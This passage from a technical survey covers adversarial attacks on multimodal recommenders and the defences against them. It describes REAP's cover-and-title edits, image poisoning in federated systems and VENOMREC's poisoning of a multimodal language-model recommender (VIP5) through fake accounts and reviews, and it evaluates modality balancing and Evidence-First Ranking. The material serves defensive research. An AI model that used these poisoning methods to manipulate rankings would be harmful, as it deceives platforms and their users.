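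## Recommenders that combine images with text or video

Most tests so far attack or protect a single picture per item. But a seller who uploads a picture also writes a title and description, and a video creator also chooses a cover and hashtags. If a recommender uses all of these, an attacker can change any of them, or several at once.

### Several inputs, one score

Text can enter the simplified VBPR score in the same way as the picture:

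s(u,i) = γ_u·(γ_i + E f_i + G t_i)

Here t_i is a vector of text features and G is a learned matrix for them. If an attacker changes the image features by Δf and the text features by Δt, the score changes by

Δs = γ_u·E Δf + γ_u·G Δt

When a recommender combines images with text, even a perfect image filter removes only the altered picture's effect on an item's score. Suppose the picture adds 0.8 to the score and a rewritten title adds 0.7. A filter that removes 90% of the picture's effect still leaves 0.78 of the total increase of 1.5.

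In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang and colleagues tested REAP, an attack that edits a new video's cover and title. Without a defence, the attack moved videos past 33.2% of the catalogue. Blurring all text on the covers reduced this only to 29.6%, because the attack could still add hashtags to the title.

Many newer recommenders get both image and text features from CLIP, a public pair of networks that give similar vectors to matching images and text. An attacker can therefore alter a product's image and title so that their vectors move towards the same point. Words written in an image can also affect its features, since CLIP treats them as visual concepts, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite.

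Some recommenders use a multimodal language model, which processes text and images together. VIP5, for example, combines the text and image features of the items in a user's history into one sequence and generates recommendations from it. The text can affect how the model uses the images, so the score has no separate image term like γ_u·E f_i for an operator to measure or limit.

### Letting one input make up for another

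A second input can also help the defender. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing*, attacked five recommenders by changing their image and text features by up to 5% of each vector's length. In one case, the attack cut the visual part of a liked item's score from 2.30 to 0.15, but the textual part only from 2.23 to 1.59. The text still favoured the item, but not enough to make up for the visual loss.

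Their defence, modality balancing, trains the stronger input to compensate for the weaker one. Suppose images are weaker. For a chosen item i and an unchosen item j, training looks for a small change to i's image features that makes i look more like j to the recommender. Let d_v be the visual score that i loses through this change, and d_t its lead over j in textual score. Training adds the loss

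max(d_v − d_t, 0)

If the item could lose 1.0 and its textual lead is 0.4, the loss is 0.6. Training can reduce this loss by widening the textual lead or making the visual score less sensitive to image changes.

The table shows Recall@20 for two of the recommenders. Each cell gives the result on clean data and then under attack.

| Dataset and recommender | No defence | Adversarial training | Modality balancing |
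|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.066 → 0.025 | 0.061 → 0.036 | 0.063 → 0.050 |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.063 → 0.030 | 0.055 → 0.033 | 0.062 → 0.051 |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.042 → 0.025 | 0.037 → 0.027 | 0.041 → 0.029 |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.034 → 0.010 | 0.028 → 0.019 | 0.032 → 0.019 |

Balancing helped much more on Baby than on Clothing. Averaged across all five recommenders, it lowered clean Recall@20 by 2.9% on Baby and 1.9% on Clothing, smaller drops than adversarial training caused.

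An operator has to find out which input is weaker. Shang and colleagues judged images to be weaker on the Baby dataset and text to be weaker on Clothing, but not every recommender fitted this pattern. On Baby, VBPR did worse under attack with text alone (0.016) than with images alone (0.026).

Shang and colleagues changed feature vectors rather than pictures, and tested only an untargeted attack. A seller promoting an item usually writes its title too, and a recommender that relies more on text gives a manipulated title more influence. Balancing therefore seems most useful when the stronger input is one sellers cannot edit, such as a category the platform assigns.

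### Images as protection against malicious users

*Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures* (2023) shows that product images can help protect a recommender from attack. In a federated recommender, users' devices help train the model, so malicious users can promote an item by sending the server manipulated updates. The study argues that this works because interaction data are sparse. When the recommender also used product images, existing attacks of this kind failed "in reasonable settings".

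The images usually come from outside the platform, so an attacker can gradually alter an item's picture during training, which is called *image poisoning*. The shared model parameters probably make this easier, because they reveal how the recommender currently uses image features. A seller on an ordinary platform would have to estimate this from many uploads. Combining image poisoning with manipulated updates made the recommender even more vulnerable.

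The study's countermeasure is the diffusion purifier and detector described earlier. An operator should also test it on images from Chen and colleagues' diffusion attack. Locking each image after its first upload would block gradual changes.

### VENOMREC

In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who coordinates changes to images and text. The attacker controls a few user accounts, by default 0.1% of the total (about 39 on Amazon Clothing). These accounts can have false purchase histories and post reviews with pictures. The attack takes effect when the platform fine-tunes its recommender on this material. The attacker does not know the recommender's parameters but knows which public networks it builds on, such as CLIP.

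The attack first averages the features of bestsellers in the item's category and uses the result as its target. It then finds the words and image regions that most affect the combined features in a substitute model. It changes the image features and the words in turn, rechecking after each round which parts matter most. Finally, it places the altered item in the histories of the controlled accounts.

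The main target was VIP5. On Clothing, Guan and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time. ER@k here leaves out the controlled accounts:

| What the attacker changes | ER@5 | ER@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Purchase histories | 0.014 | 0.267 |
| Histories and images | 0.035 | 0.417 |
| Histories, images and text, without coordination | 0.072 | 0.562 |
| Histories, images and text, with coordination | 0.116 | 0.717 |

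Changing the text as well as the image raised ER@20 by 0.14, and coordinating the two changes raised it by another 0.16. Guan and colleagues also compare VENOMREC with two image-only attacks, INSA and EXPA, which reached 0.087 and 0.125. That comparison overstates the benefit of changing both inputs, because VENOMREC's false histories alone achieved a higher ER@20 than either attack.

They argue that unaltered text normally limits the effect of an altered image. In the table, changing only the images added 0.15 to ER@20, which suggests that this protection is partial.

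VENOMREC also beat Shadowcast, an earlier attack on models that combine images and text, on a more conventional recommender and on short videos. With a larger language model in VIP5, though, VENOMREC's advantage sometimes almost disappeared. On Amazon Toys, for example, it reached an ER@20 of 0.965, compared with 0.954 for inserting the item at random places in purchase histories.

The high exposure rates may not carry over to a real shop, for three reasons:

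- **Few target items.** The main results on Clothing match those the paper lists for a single promoted item. With five items, ER@20 fell to 0.130 per item. Guan and colleagues partly blame competition between the items, but five items fit easily into a top 20. The single item may have been unusually easy to promote, or the few accounts may not have been enough for five.
- **Short lists.** VIP5 put the right item in the top 10 in 22% of cases. In Shang and colleagues' full ranking of a Clothing dataset of the same size, the best recommender managed 4.4%. VIP5 therefore probably ranked far fewer candidates, which makes a place in the top 20 easier to reach.
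- **No altered pictures.** The attack changes image features that CLIP has already extracted. An attacker would still have to produce a picture with those features that survives the platform's upload process.

Guan and colleagues tested three defences: looking for suspicious purchase histories, standardising the text and removing rare words. ER@20 on Clothing stayed above 0.63 with each. None of the three cleans or inspects images. A defence that did so would have to cover pictures in customer reviews as well as sellers' product photographs, because VENOMREC enters through reviews.

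### Why matching text and image may prove little

A platform that uses CLIP could check whether an item's picture and text still match by computing the cosine similarity between their vectors and flagging the item if it is too low.

Comparing the vectors of a product's picture and title can catch an attack that changes only one of them. Suppose the vectors of an unaltered picture and its title are 40 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.77. Turning the picture's vector another 30 degrees away from the title's lowers the cosine to 0.34. If the attacker turns both vectors by 30 degrees in the same direction, the cosine stays at 0.77 and the comparison misses the attack, although both inputs now resemble something else.

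VENOMREC rejects word changes that make the text match the image much less well. Its target also comes from the item's own category, so a shoe can keep a title that describes a shoe. An image-only attack can also try to pass a check that the image and text match. Ling and colleagues, for example, use CLIP in training AUV-Fusion to keep the altered picture's meaning close to the original.

It is unclear how well VENOMREC would pass a check that compares images with text, because nobody has tested this and the paper's own measure is ambiguous. On Clothing, the measure falls from 0.0306 for unaltered items to 0.0033 after the attack. The main text treats it as a deviation, so a lower value would be better for the attacker. The appendix defines it as the cosine between image and text, in which case the attack made them match less well and a check might detect it. A platform could test this by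 computing the cosine for its own honest listings and for altered ones. If many honest listings match poorly, the check will raise too many false alarms to be useful.

### Ranking a video by what it shows

Wang and colleagues' method, Evidence-First Ranking (EFR), ranks new videos mainly by their footage and limits how much the cover, title and hashtags (the *packaging*) can affect the score. It does not judge whether a cover or title is misleading.

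EFR takes 16 frames from across the whole video and blurs any text in them, so that a caption in the footage cannot influence the score. It weights each frame by the share of the video it represents and turns the result into a vector e_i of length 1. The packaging then adds a small correction:

z_i = e_i + κ·g·r

The vector r comes from the packaging and has a length of at most 1. The number g, between 0 and 1, is meant to be small when the packaging does not match the footage. The operator sets the limit κ, which the paper writes as γ. The score is h_u·z_i, where h_u is a user vector of length 1, so the packaging can raise or lower the score by at most κ compared with the footage alone. This holds for any packaging, including edits that no one has thought of. (An edit could gain up to 2κ if the original packaging had lowered the score by κ.)

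Established videos keep their usual ranking model, because a model that uses only footage ranks them poorly. The two models' scores are not comparable, so EFR merges the lists by *rank percentile*, an item's position as a percentage of the catalogue. Merging by standardised scores instead filled 46% of the top ten with new videos and cut NDCG@10 by 34%. Since a video's percentile depends only on its score, the platform can calculate how far, at most, any packaging could raise its rank.

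Wang and colleagues tested EFR on MicroLens, a collection of 19,738 short videos, with SigLIP features. *Attack gain* is the average rise in percentile points from REAP among users with unrelated interests:

| System | NDCG@10, established videos | Recall@100, new videos | Attack gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0469 | 0.113 | 29.2 | – |
| EFR, κ = 0 (footage only) | 0.0454 | 0.164 | 0 | 0 |
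| EFR, κ = 0.02 | 0.0451 | 0.170 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| EFR, κ = 0.05 | 0.0452 | 0.168 | 10.9 | 16.4 |
| EFR, κ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.156 | 17.4 | 27.7 |
| EFR, κ = 0.2 | 0.0465 | 0.141 | 23.4 | 38.8 |

With κ = 0.02, EFR reduced the attack gain by 81% and recommended new videos more accurately, but it lowered NDCG@10 by about 4%. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen κ = 0.1 before seeing results, and that setting reduced the gain by only 40%. A platform most concerned with preventing manipulation might prefer to use footage alone, which removes the gain completely and is nearly as accurate as EFR with κ = 0.02.

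The improvement for new videos did not appear on a second, smaller dataset. With CLIP features, Recall@100 for new videos fell from 0.029 without a defence to 0.025 with κ = 0.02, though the attack gain also fell, from 31.1 to 5.6. Footage is less informative for some videos, such as static slideshows, and EFR does not yet use sound or speech.

The guarantee covers only changes to the packaging. A creator can still splice in footage from a popular video. Replacing 5% of a video this way, together with the best packaging edit, gained about 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. Wang and colleagues argue that a recommender should respond when a video's content changes, and that identifying stolen footage is a separate problem. They do not report testing adversarial noise added to the frames.

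### Limiting a claim or restoring an image

EFR and reconstruction networks fail in different ways. A reconstruction network tries to recover the original image, so how well it protects against a particular alteration depends on how well it removes it. Whatever it misses still affects the score, with no fixed limit. EFR does not change the cover image, but limits how much any cover, altered or not, can affect the score. It therefore also works against captions and stickers, which a reconstruction network is not designed to remove.

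Limiting the influence of cover images also reduces the use of helpful information in unaltered covers, a drawback that cleaning the images avoids. This matters little when the footage shows what the video is about. A shoe shop often has no such alternative, since the seller's photographs are the main evidence of what a new shoe looks like.

A shop could adopt the limit without the video, though nobody has tested this version. If the shop shortens E f_i to length κ whenever it is longer, replacing an item's picture can change user u's score for that item by at most 2κ‖γ_u‖. In the four-item example, the first user's vector (2, 1) has a length of 2.24. With κ = 0.1, no replacement could change that user's score by more than 0.45, whereas the altered picture of item D added 1.0. An unaltered picture could add no more than 0.22, so the shop would have to rank new items mostly by other information,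 such as category and price.

Adversarial training could in principle keep more of the information in the packaging, but it performed worse in Wang and colleagues' tests. AMR cut the attack gain to 2.4 points but lowered NDCG@10 by 36%. UAT-MC, which Xian and colleagues had tested only on altered feature vectors, cut the gain to 16.5 points and lowered NDCG@10 by 13%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a recommender on realistic edits. One version penalised any rise in score after an edit, and the attack then lowered videos' ranks by 22.7 points on average. However, the model had learned to penalise edited covers in general. Honest creators who repeated their own title on the cover lost 39.6 points, compared with 10.3 without the defence. Tests of any defence should therefore include honest edits.

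### Which image defences carry over

| Defence | Use with several inputs | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Can clean each picture before CLIP reads it, but probably needs retraining for CLIP's features | Coordinated image and text changes, and video frames |
| Detection of altered images | Can flag a picture even if it matches the text | False alarms on covers with captions and stickers, and attacks that also change the text |
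| Compression and re-encoding | Video processing stopped one pixel attack almost completely | Pixel attacks on video that allow for the processing |
| Freezing and upload limits | Can also cover titles, descriptions and hashtags | The effect on attacks that change several inputs |

Yin and colleagues tested their reconstruction network and detector only on recommenders that use images but not text or video. Their perceptual loss compares images by their ResNet50 features, so a network trained with it may fail to remove alterations that affect CLIP more than ResNet50.

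The test plan from the previous section also applies to these recommenders if the attacker can change every input that a real seller controls. The evaluator should attack the picture alone, the text alone and both together, with the image defence running each time. If the text-only attack gives the item enough exposure, improving the image filter will not protect the ranking.
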